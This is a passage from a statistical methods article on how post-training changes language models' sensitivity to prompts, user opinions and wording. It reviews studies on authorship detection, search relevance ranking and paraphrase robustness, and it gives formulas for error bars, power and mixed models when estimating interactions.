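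The formula also describes an optimum that real training may not reach. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that the KL divergence between the actual model and the optimal one measures the shortfall. If training has come closer to the optimum on prompts without an opinion than on prompts with one, an interaction can appear that isn't in the reward. With a weak KL penalty, the optimum itself becomes extreme. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward very few outcomes and that the KL penalty only restrains this pressure. Log-odds are hard to estimate from samples when the model almost never gives the answers being compared.

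When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, y includes the reasoning as well as the answer. The probability of a final answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that end in it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the formula still holds for the answer's log-odds. If the reward also favors a certain style of reasoning, a user's opinion can change how often each answer follows reasoning in that style. This can produce an interaction even though the reward doesn't depend on the opinion itself.

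### Six models judging authorship and truth

Laubrock's study of how well models tell AI texts from human ones uses a d' that neither a threshold shift nor sharpening can change. It tested models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on German texts (300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries). Each text's score was the log-odds of "AI" against "human". Graded scores were necessary because in 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

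In a second task, on public data, the models judged 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d' before and after post-training. Both versions of each model got the same plain prompt. The highest possible d' for the negated statements is 4.54.

| | Chats | News | Textbooks | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
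| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

For authorship, d' fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (p = 0.012, counting each model family as one observation). In seven of the 14 cases, the base model already ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, and post-training strengthened that reversed ranking, so lower sensitivity explains only some of the decreases. On news texts, for example, Qwen3 responded more strongly after post-training, but in the wrong direction.

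The average decline is more robust than the declines for individual models and texts. Across three wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.03), but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings. When the question came before the text, the mean change was similar but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16).

For negated statements, post-training instead raised d' in the four models that had judged them poorly. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "false" almost every time. A badly placed threshold could produce that, but not the base Apertus d' of −0.88, which means that false statements tended to get higher log-odds of "true" than true ones did. The results for the two Gemma models are less certain, because their base versions put only 18 to 32% of their probability on the two permitted answers.

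In the models that Laubrock could test after each training stage, most of the clear changes came with supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, Apertus's d' went from +0.43 to −0.04 on textbook summaries and from −0.88 to 4.54 on negated statements, and it changed little afterward. The reward formula does not cover these changes. The same training lowered d' on one judgment and raised it on another, which is a reason not to claim that post-training makes models more or less sensitive in general. In a separate training experiment, Laubrock could raise or lower d' by adding labeled examples.

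### Could sharpening explain the response to a stated base rate?

Laubrock's other manipulation was the sentence that put the share of AI texts at 20% or 80%. An ideal observer adds the log-odds of the stated share to the evidence in the text. The evidence stays the same, so the ideal shift between the two statements is

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

This manipulation should move the criterion and leave d' unchanged, and it roughly did. In the 14 comparisons where answers varied enough to show a shift, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d' moved reliably in only three.

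The table gives the average shift in log-odds. The last two columns show how much the shift varied from text to text, as a percentage of its average size.

| | Base shift | Tuned shift | Ratio | Variation, base | Variation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 59 | 44% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | 22 | 22% | 21% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | 15 | 34% | 32% |
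| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 5.4 | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | 2.6 | 19% | 13% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.0 | 21% | 16% |

Sharpening could explain why five families went from less than the ideal shift to more, because multiplying a shift of 1.00 by any k above 2.77 takes it past the ideal. But the ideal shift is a meaningful benchmark only if the log-odds are the model's real estimate of the probability, and after sharpening they would not be.

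Sharpening would multiply the differences between texts by the same k as the shift. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the tuned ones. Even dividing the largest tuned value by the smallest base value gives a k of only about 14. Sharpening alone therefore cannot explain the ratios of 59 and 22 for the Gemma models, or the ratio of 15 for Apertus, though that one is only slightly above the limit.

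A more direct comparison divides each shift by the spread of the model's log-odds. If sharpening were the whole explanation, this ratio would be the same before and after post-training. It rose in five families and fell in OLMo 3, from 3.3 to 2.0 standard deviations. Across all the families, the ratios ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 in the base models and from 2.0 to 5.3 in the tuned ones. OLMo 3's raw shift barely changed, but its log-odds became about 1.7 times as spread out, so the stated share lost influence relative to the texts.

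How much of the increase sharpening explains also depends on the wording. In three model families, Laubrock repeated the test with a sentence that named the share of human texts first. The relative shift in Gemma 3 4B still rose, from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations. The raw shift grew 35-fold, which implies that sharpening accounts for a factor of about seven. In OLMo 2, the relative shift went from 2.5 to 2.4, so sharpening could explain that model's entire increase under this wording.

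Sharpening also explains why the stated share shifted all texts by nearly the same amount in the base models but by quite different amounts in the tuned ones. Relative to the average shift, the variation was no larger after post-training in any of the six families. Laubrock instead takes the difference as a sign that the share no longer acted as a pure shift of the criterion.

Sharpening accounts for a large part of the base-rate result, but not all of it in most families. How much remains is uncertain, because Laubrock gives no confidence intervals for the relative shifts and the spread between texts is an imperfect measure of k. Post-training also changed how the models ranked the texts, which sharpening alone cannot do, so some of the added spread may be a new response to the texts. Measuring the log-odds shift from a third manipulation, unrelated to the texts or the stated share, would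 give a better estimate of k.

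## Measuring sensitivity as spread across wordings

Wording sensitivity, unlike a response effect, involves no single manipulation. For K paraphrases of an instruction, it is the standard deviation of the model's K scores:

S = √[ Σ (M_k − M̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Here M_k is the score with paraphrase k, and M̄ is the average of the K scores. The change in wording sensitivity is ΔS, the tuned model's S minus the base model's.

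Because S doesn't record which wordings score higher, ΔS can be zero even when tuning changed how the model responds to them. If a base model scores 60%, 65% and 70% with three paraphrases and its tuned version scores 80%, 75% and 70% with the same three, S is 5 points for both models, even though the paraphrase that scored lowest before tuning now scores highest.

### Why the more accurate model looks steadier

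Suppose tuning raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and wording has no effect on either version. A researcher tests each paraphrase on a different random sample of 200 items. An accuracy p measured on N items has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N), which is 3.2 points before tuning and 2.1 after. Scores will vary by about that much across paraphrases, so S will fall from about 3.2 to about 2.1, although its true value is zero both times. Tuning will seem to have cut wording sensitivity by a third.

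Using more items reduces the noise, but halving it takes 800 items per paraphrase. Adding paraphrases only measures the same noise more precisely. The bias also remains when wording has a real effect. If both models have a true spread of 2 points, their expected measured spreads are about 3.8 and 2.9 points. Floors and ceilings can also shrink real wording effects in percentage points.

### Same items, subtraction and resampling

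The first remedy is to use the same items for every wording, so that differences in item difficulty cancel. How much this helps depends on the model. If the 70% model always gets the same 140 items right, S drops to zero. If it has a 70% chance on every item and samples its answers, S stays at 3.2. In general, with the same N items throughout,

expected S² = V(wording) + [V(item × wording) + V(noise)] / N

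V(wording), which the researcher wants to estimate, is the variance between the wordings' average scores over all possible items. V(item × wording) covers wording changes that raise scores on some items and lower them on others, and V(noise) is the variation between repeated runs of one prompt. Using fresh items would add the variance in item difficulty inside the brackets.

To remove the unwanted part, a researcher can arrange the scores in a table of items by wordings, subtract each item's average and each wording's average, and compute the variance of what remains. Dividing this variance by N gives the amount to subtract from S². In the example with fresh items, this amount is p(1−p)/N, and subtracting it brings 3.8 and 2.9 back to 2 points each. The corrected variance can be negative when the true spread is small. Setting negative values to zero would bring back some of the bias, so it's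 better to compare the corrected variances directly.

Estimating the noise item by item also matters because it can make the estimate much more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this approach with running a whole test several times and taking the variance of the total scores. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but in the paper's example the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance.

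Resampling gives the uncertainty of ΔS. The researcher draws items at random with replacement, keeps each item's results for all wordings and both models together, and recomputes ΔS thousands of times. Each repetition has to include the subtraction, because every resample adds more noise of the same kind and so does not remove the bias.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a share instead of a standard deviation, dividing the variance between paraphrases by the total variance of a model's answers. With n sampled answers per paraphrase, this share is near 1/n even for a model whose answers don't depend on wording, so it is about a third with three answers. Sharpening can also raise the share. If the variance between paraphrases stays at 1 while the variance between repeated answers falls from 9 to 1, the true share rises from 10% to 50%, even though wording shifts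 the answers no further than before.

### A claim about which paraphrases?

S describes only the paraphrases in the study, but readers usually want to know about others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) frames this as how far a score generalizes to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate of the spread across all acceptable wordings. Even if they were drawn at random from those wordings, with normally distributed scores and no other noise, an S of 2 points would be compatible with a true spread of 1.4 to 3.7 points.

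The paraphrases must also ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. If one version asks for a letter and another for a number, S mixes the effects of phrasing and answer format.

### Fine-tuning a model to judge search results

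Choi's study of instruction sensitivity meets most of these requirements. The main task was to rank passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and texts. Choi fine-tuned each model on 10,000 query–passage pairs with one fixed instruction, and repeated the training with three random seeds. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten test paraphrases, which were then manually screened to check that they kept the task and the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant". None repeated a training instruction word for word.

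For each test query, every model reranked the same 100 passages by the log-probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant". The score was nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the list. Its maximum of 1 is shown here as 100 points. Instruction A asked whether the passage answers the query, and instruction B added a strict definition of relevance. The intervals come from resampling the queries.

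| Qwen3 | S before | S after, A | S after, B | ΔS with A (95% interval) | ΔS with B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 | −6.40 (−8.46 to −4.18) | −6.07 (−7.81 to −4.07) |
| 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 | −1.89 (−3.39 to −0.72) | −1.80 (−3.22 to −0.51) |
| 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 | −0.39 (−1.51 to +0.32) | +0.63 (−0.73 to +1.66) |

In the 1.7B model, training with A raised the score on the worst paraphrase from 20 to 48 points and on the best one from 48 to 54. A ceiling on scores cannot explain the narrower spread, since the average after training was only 52. Choi did not subtract noise, but the scores involve no random sampling and every wording used the same queries, so the large reductions in spread at the two smaller sizes are probably real.

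At 8B, neither instruction clearly changed S, but S was 1.03 points higher after training with B than with A (95% interval 0.21 to 1.73). This comparison is more precise because both changes are measured from the same starting S, so its error cancels. The difference was positive for all three seeds (1.16, 0.64 and 1.28), although three runs are little evidence of how much training varies. The difference between C, another strict instruction, and A was 1.06 points.

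These intervals account for variation across queries but not across paraphrases, and the results depend heavily on the shortest paraphrase. That paraphrase, "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two labels, was the 8B model's worst wording after training with B. Without it, the scores averaged over seeds give an S of about 1.3 both before and after training, so the apparent increase disappears. The difference between B and A also shrinks by about two fifths. Neither the short paraphrase nor instruction A includes a strict definition of relevance, so training with A may look better for robustness partly because A resembles the test.

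Results were mixed for other models of similar size. In Gemma-2-9B, S fell from 0.86 to 0.59 with A and to 0.83 with B. The difference between A and B was in the same direction as in Qwen3-8B, but its interval includes zero (−0.13 to 0.86). In Mistral-7B, S fell from 1.74 to 1.65 with A and to 1.55 with B. All the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures only the effect of additional training on one task.

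### When the scoring method changes the answer

Choi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge Amazon product searches, using one of two instructions, E1 or E10. In free generation, the model wrote its label, and in forced choice, a program picked the label with the higher probability. The table gives S in points of accuracy.

| | Before | After, E1 | After, E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
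| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Training appeared to increase wording sensitivity when it was measured with free generation, but to reduce it or leave it unchanged when it was measured with forced choice. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, and the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so invalid answers are not the main reason for the disagreement. Choi concludes that measured sensitivity depends on the scoring method.

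The evidence for this is weak. Choi gives no intervals for these values, and the accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests about 600 test items. One answer would then change accuracy by 0.17 points, almost as much as the rise from 1.21 to 1.41. The test's ten wordings also included the training instructions, and each trained model scored best on the instruction it was trained with. Without E1, and with scores averaged over seeds, S falls under both methods for the model trained on E1, from about 1.2 to 0.8 in free generation and from 1.4 to 0.8 in forced choice. For the model trained on E10, the two methods still disagree when E10 is left out.

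Scoring made a much larger difference in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven tuned models with 12 prompt templates. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the listed options, and its accuracy across templates ranged from 25% (chance) to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model graded its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and others numbered the options instead of lettering them, so scoring by probabilities probably missed many correct answers. Probabilities are less risky in Choi's ranking test, because every paraphrase asks for the same two words.

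Strict format rules can have the same effect. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight tuned models to classify news items and reply in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original prompt and 31.2% with one paraphrase, while its category labels stayed largely the same. Counting unreadable JSON as a wrong answer would make the model's judgments about news look far more sensitive to wording than they are.

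Wording can still change individual answers when the scoring is right. People who checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC questions found that the model got 14% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. These changes mostly cancel in the average, which is why the standard deviation of the average can be so small. Hua and colleagues tested no base models. A scorer that makes more errors on base models than on tuned ones, and more under some wordings than others, could make it look as if tuning had made the models steadier.

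### Fifty models and another kind of "interaction"

The broadest comparison of base and tuned models comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a study of 50 open models. Their "interactions" are between words in the input, not between training and prompt. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. To find these interactions, the researchers masked every possible combination of words in a multiple-choice question and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer each time. From these log-odds, they calculated how much each group of words adds beyond its smaller subgroups.

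They then changed only the formatting, for instance from "Answer:" to "ANSWER::", and measured how much the contributions of the important word groups changed relative to their average size. The index runs from 0, when no contribution changes, to 2, when every contribution disappears or reverses sign. Sharpening multiplies all contributions by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the index.

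The tuned model had the lower index in 14 of 15 pairs, with OLMoE as the exception, but the average drop is only 0.09 from a base value of 1.65, or about 5%. The largest drop, in Qwen2-7B, is hard to interpret because the researchers masked words with different tokens in the base and tuned versions. Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning for the lower index, but comparing a base model with a released chat model cannot separate the effect of that stage from the effects of the rest of post-training.

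Two other measures, based on how far the network's final internal state moves when the formatting changes, show no consistent effect of tuning. The tuned model was steadier in seven of the 15 pairs by one measure and in nine by the other. Qin and colleagues argue that these measures are too coarse, partly because they contradict the view that tuned models are more robust. That argument is circular if the same comparison is meant to test that view. Their better argument is that the word contributions add up exactly to the model's output, whereas a large shift in internal state may leave the answer unchanged.

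For Llama-3-8B, the conclusion can depend on the training and the measure. In Qin and colleagues' study, the index is 1.66 for the base model and 1.47 for Meta's tuned version. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* fine-tuned the same base model in the conventional way on three different datasets and found higher prompt sensitivity each time, using another index, POSIX. Giving less weight to the response tokens during training lowered that sensitivity, so the same examples can produce a more or less sensitive model depending on the training objective.

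## Error bars and sample sizes for an interaction

Error bars on an estimated interaction should show how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new items, new wordings or new samples of the models' answers. The base and tuned *checkpoints* (saved versions of a network's weights) stay the same across these repeats, so the error bars do not include variation from training the model again.

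### One interaction for each item

When every item appears in all four cells, each item i has its own interaction:

d_i = (T1_i − T0_i) − (B1_i − B0_i)

The estimated interaction is the average of the per-item interactions d_i, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by √I, where I is the number of items. If the interactions of 100 items have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is 3.5 points. Each item's difficulty has already canceled out of its d_i, and the spread of the d_i already includes the noise from sampling answers.

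Much of the current advice on error bars for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. To compare two models, he takes the difference in their scores on each question and computes the standard error of the average difference. Replacing that difference with d_i extends the method to an interaction.

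### Thousands of answers from twenty items

The d_i differ from each other partly because the true interaction varies between items, with a standard deviation that we can call τ. They also differ because each rate comes from a limited number of sampled answers. One yes/no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". Averaging R answers divides this by R, and an interaction adds the noise of four cells. If p is about the same in all of them, the variance of the estimated interaction is

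[τ² + 4p(1 − p)/R] / I

The table uses 100 items, p = 0.5 and τ = 0.15 (15 percentage points). *Power* is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 to reach the significance threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates land beyond it.

| Answers per item and cell (R) | Answers in total | Standard error | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power |
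|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10.1 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 40,000 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Unlimited | – | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |

The last row gives the minimum standard error, which researchers can lower only by adding items. With 20 items, it is 3.4 points no matter how many answers they collect. Suppose they sample 500 answers per item in each cell, or 40,000 in total. If they treat all the answers as independent, they get a standard error of 1.0 point, but the correct figure is 3.5. Using the smaller figure, they would report a significant interaction 58% of the time even if the true average were zero. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent. Burnat and Davidson's 280 responses per model and framing came from 20 items, so their check that resampled items is more informative than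 the count of responses.

For the same number of answers, more items always do at least as well as more samples. A thousand items with one answer per cell give a standard error of 3.2 points, while 100 items with ten answers give 3.5 and 20 items with fifty give 4.6. But good items are expensive to write. If one new item costs as much as c rounds of four answers, the formula gives the best number of answers per cell as

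R = √[c · 4p(1 − p)] / τ

In the example, this is about 7 when an item costs as much as one round and about 67 when it costs as much as 100 rounds.

For one-token answers, researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the answer probabilities directly from the network, which brings the standard error down to the floor with one pass per cell. Miller recommends this where possible but advises against lowering the temperature to get the same result. In his example, a model's probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero also changes what the study measures, because an opinion that moves a probability from 10% to 45% then shows no effect.

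### When an interaction needs four or sixteen times the data

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, compares an interaction with an average effect from the same study. Let N independent answers, each with standard deviation σ, be split evenly over the four cells. The average response effect is the difference between the N/2 answers with the manipulation and the N/2 without it, so its standard error is

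√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 answers each:

√[4 · σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the data to reach the same ratio of estimate to standard error. An interaction half that size needs sixteen times the data, because the standard error must be halved once more.

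The factor of sixteen depends on the interaction being half the average effect. In his second post on the rule, from 2023, Gelman works through other cases, which apply directly to a base and a tuned model.

| Base model's response effect | Tuned model's response effect | Average | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
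| 10 points | 30 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 points | 40 points | 20 | 40 | the same |

In case B from the first section, where the effects were 10 and 25 points, the factor is about 5.4. The comparison also changes if we compare the interaction with one model's response effect, estimated from that model's half of the answers. The interaction's standard error is then only √2 times that effect's, and an interaction as large as the effect needs twice the data.

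Higher-order interactions need larger samples to estimate with the same precision. A 2026 review, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, quotes Byar's point that a three-way interaction has sixteen times the variance of a main effect. Testing whether the interaction between training and a user's opinion differs between two halves of the items requires estimating a three-way interaction.

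Uneven cell sizes make the estimate even less precise. Ding gives the variance of an interaction as the sum of each cell's variance divided by its number of observations, so the smallest cell dominates. Cell sizes can become uneven when a base model often gives invalid answers. With p = 0.5 and 100 usable answers in each cell, the standard error is 10 points. If one cell has only 20, the standard error rises to 14 points, and unlimited data in the other three cells would lower it only to 11.

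### What pairing by item gains

The calculation with N independent answers assumes that each cell has its own items. Pairing, which means using the same items in all four cells, lowers the standard error by an amount that depends on the number of answers per item. Suppose each cell has 100 items, and the rate of agreement varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 points around an average of 50%. With one answer per item, pairing lowers the standard error from 10 points to about 8. With 100 answers per item, it lowers it from 6 points to 1.7, because nearly all of the unpaired error then comes from differences between items.

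Pairing can also reduce the factor of four. If the response effects of the base and tuned models have the same variance v across items and correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + ρ)/2 and their difference, the interaction, has variance 2v(1 − ρ). The interaction's variance is four times the average's when ρ is 0, but the two are equal when ρ is 0.6. If a user's opinion moves both models on largely the same items, and the researchers sample enough answers or read probabilities, an interaction may need no more items than an equally large average effect. The variance from sampling answers is still four times as large for the interaction.

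Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires only a different calculation on existing data. The gain applies to any comparison in which models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

### Significant results from small studies

A study with 80% power for an average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. In Gelman's calculation, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and an estimate must exceed 1.96 to be significant. Estimates that pass this threshold average 2.4, more than three times the true value.

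With 100 items and one answer per cell, the standard error is about 10 points, so a true interaction of 7 points would usually go undetected. Estimates that did reach significance would be at least 20 points in either direction and average about 24 points in size. About 4% of them would have the wrong sign. A large, barely significant estimate from a small study is therefore weak evidence that the interaction is large. A follow-up study planned around that estimate will probably be too small.

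Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, make the same objection to taking the expected effect from a pilot study. In their example, 94 of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated patients. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so the data are consistent with effects from −4 to 12 points. If the true effect is 1 point, the study needs sixteen times as many people as one planned to detect 4 points. Detecting an interaction half that size would take sixteen times as many people as that, or roughly 250 times the number originally planned.

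They suggest starting from the effect where the treatment works as intended, halving it because real effects vary between zero and that value, and then reducing it further to account for cases with no effect. If half the cases have no effect, which is their default, an opinion that moves agreement by 20 points on the items where it works as intended would move it by 5 points on average. The defaults come from judgment about medicine and social science, and a model that is nearly certain of most answers might have far more items with no effect. The smallest interaction that would matter in use is a firmer basis for planning, and it is also the margin for an equivalence test. In the example with τ = 0.15, detecting an interaction of 3 points takes about 280 items with 100 answers per cell, or about 1,070 items with 10 answers per cell.

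### Wordings and items from the same source

Pilots are more useful for finding out where the variance comes from. Suppose the study puts each item in W wordings, the interaction varies between wordings with a standard deviation of ω, and an extra standard deviation κ describes wordings that work differently on different items. The variance becomes

τ²/I + ω²/W + κ²/(I·W) + 4p(1 − p)/(I·W·R)

Adding items or samples does not shrink the second term. If ω is 5 points, a study with two wordings has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. In the example with 100 items, 100 answers per cell and κ set to zero, the standard error is 5.3 points with one wording, 3.9 with two and 2.2 with ten. The standard error of 1.8 points in the earlier table is correct only for a claim about the one wording used.

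*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates such variance components from a pilot and then projects the error of other designs. On the knowledge test MMLU, differences between questions within a subject made up 72% of the variance of the average score, while everything related to prompt wording made up only 2.7%. The planned design used its budget for new questions first, then for new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error on the same budget. On a safety test, differences between judge models made up 44% of the variance.

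Those figures are for scores, and an interaction can have quite different components. If a judge is equally strict with every answer, its strictness cancels in the subtraction, but if it is strict only with the tuned model's answers to opinionated prompts, the interaction shifts by the full amount of that strictness. A pilot for an interaction should therefore include all four cells.

The paper also shows why readers should check what an error bar covers, since some benchmarks compute error bars only from repeated runs on fixed items. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test of agents, the published intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Intervals that allow for other tasks and other harnesses (the software around the model) overlap for all 16. An interval from reruns is correct for a claim about those exact items, but its width is only a lower bound on the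 uncertainty of any broader claim.

Items can also be less independent than they look. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 math problems from templates that produce many variants of one problem. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. A textbook approximation multiplies the standard error by

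√[1 + (V − 1)·r]

where V is the number of items per source and r is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu's pilots put r at 0.74, which makes the factor 2.8 for ten variants. The measured ratio was 3.5, because the comparison design drew a large share of a limited pool of templates without repeats (30 of the 40 at one difficulty level, for example), which made it unusually precise. Adding that detail brought the typical prediction to within 1% of the measured ratio, though single pilots missed by up to 16%.

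For an interaction, r is the correlation between the d_i of items from one source. It could be much lower than 0.74, since variants of a hard problem share a difficulty that cancels out of d_i. But researchers who write ten items about one medical myth should expect an opinion to have a similar effect on all ten, which would raise r.

### Random slopes for items and wordings

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates several of these sources of variation together. It adds terms to the interaction model that differ from item to item and average zero:

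y = b0 + b1·tuned + b2·manipulation + b3·tuned·manipulation
+ u0 + u1·tuned + u2·manipulation + u3·tuned·manipulation + noise

The *random intercept* u0 lets items start at different levels. The *random slopes* u1, u2 and u3 let the effects of training, the manipulation and their interaction vary between items. The standard deviation of u3 is the τ in the earlier formula. For yes/no answers, the same terms go into a logistic regression.

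Leaving out u3 assumes that every item has the same interaction, so repeated answers to one item count as new evidence. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated data with 24 units (subjects or items) and no true interaction. One factor differed between units and the other varied within them. With only a random intercept, the interaction was significant in 17% of the data sets with four observations per cell, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. With the correct random slope, the rate was about 6%.

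Barr's rule is to include the slope for the highest-order combination of factors that vary within a unit. An item appears in all four cells, so it needs the slope for *tuned* × *manipulation*. So does a paraphrase of the question, which can appear with and without the user's opinion. A paraphrase of the opinion never appears in the cells without an opinion, so it needs only a slope for *tuned*. With two or three wordings, the data can hardly determine how much results vary between wordings. Researchers can then report each wording separately and limit the claim to those wordings.

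Researchers disagree about how many slopes to include beyond the necessary one. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, advise researchers to "keep it maximal" by including every slope the design allows. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, respond that such models may fail to converge because the data cannot support them. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, respond that they can reduce statistical power.

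If a model for testing a single interaction does not converge, Barr's simulations suggest keeping the critical slope and dropping the others first. In a design with three factors, a model with only the critical slope had false-positive rates of 5 to 6%, about the same as the full model. A model with the other slopes but not the critical one had more false positives than a model with no slopes at all (24% against 20% with sixteen observations per cell).

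### Error bars with few items

Analyzing the d_i directly avoids convergence problems, as do several other methods that treat the item as the unit. *Clustered standard errors* keep the individual answers but allow answers from the same item or source to be correlated. Miller found that they were three times as large as the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. An *item bootstrap* resamples whole items, as in the uncertainty estimate for wording sensitivity. Both methods need a fair number of independent units.

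*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of one model and found that the usual interval based on the normal distribution had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. With few questions, this interval can shrink to zero width, as when a model gets everything right. In their simulations with related questions, clustered standard errors also gave wrong coverage when data were scarce. They recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a single proportion.

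When there are few sources, resampling them cannot show how much sources differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals' coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On a programming test, coverage fell to 53% with tasks from two software projects and to 0% with tasks from one. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from other data brought coverage for single-attempt scores back to 93–98%.

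*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance for small tests, using simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases, and for paired yes/no answers none of them reached the intended coverage even at 100 items. Bonett and Price's adjusted interval did better on these answers than both the bootstrap intervals and Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and an interval based on the t distribution. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

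These simulations cover differences between conditions, so applying them to a difference of differences is an extrapolation. It is reasonable when the scores are averages of many answers, because the d_i then behave much like any continuous paired score. With 20 items and roughly normal d_i, a t interval extends 2.09 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for a normal interval. A simple bootstrap interval would be about 9% narrower than the t interval.

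Bayesian models can add outside information about how much items vary, which helps when there are too few items to estimate it, but their intervals also depend on what the model lets vary. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts with similar meanings and found that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one model and attack type, their interval for the success rate was narrower than the naive method's (24 to 28%, compared with 22 to 40%), even though fewer independent prompts should widen it. Their model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate and averages over the groups it found, so the interval leaves out the variation from drawing a new set of prompts.

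## Testing many subgroups without false findings

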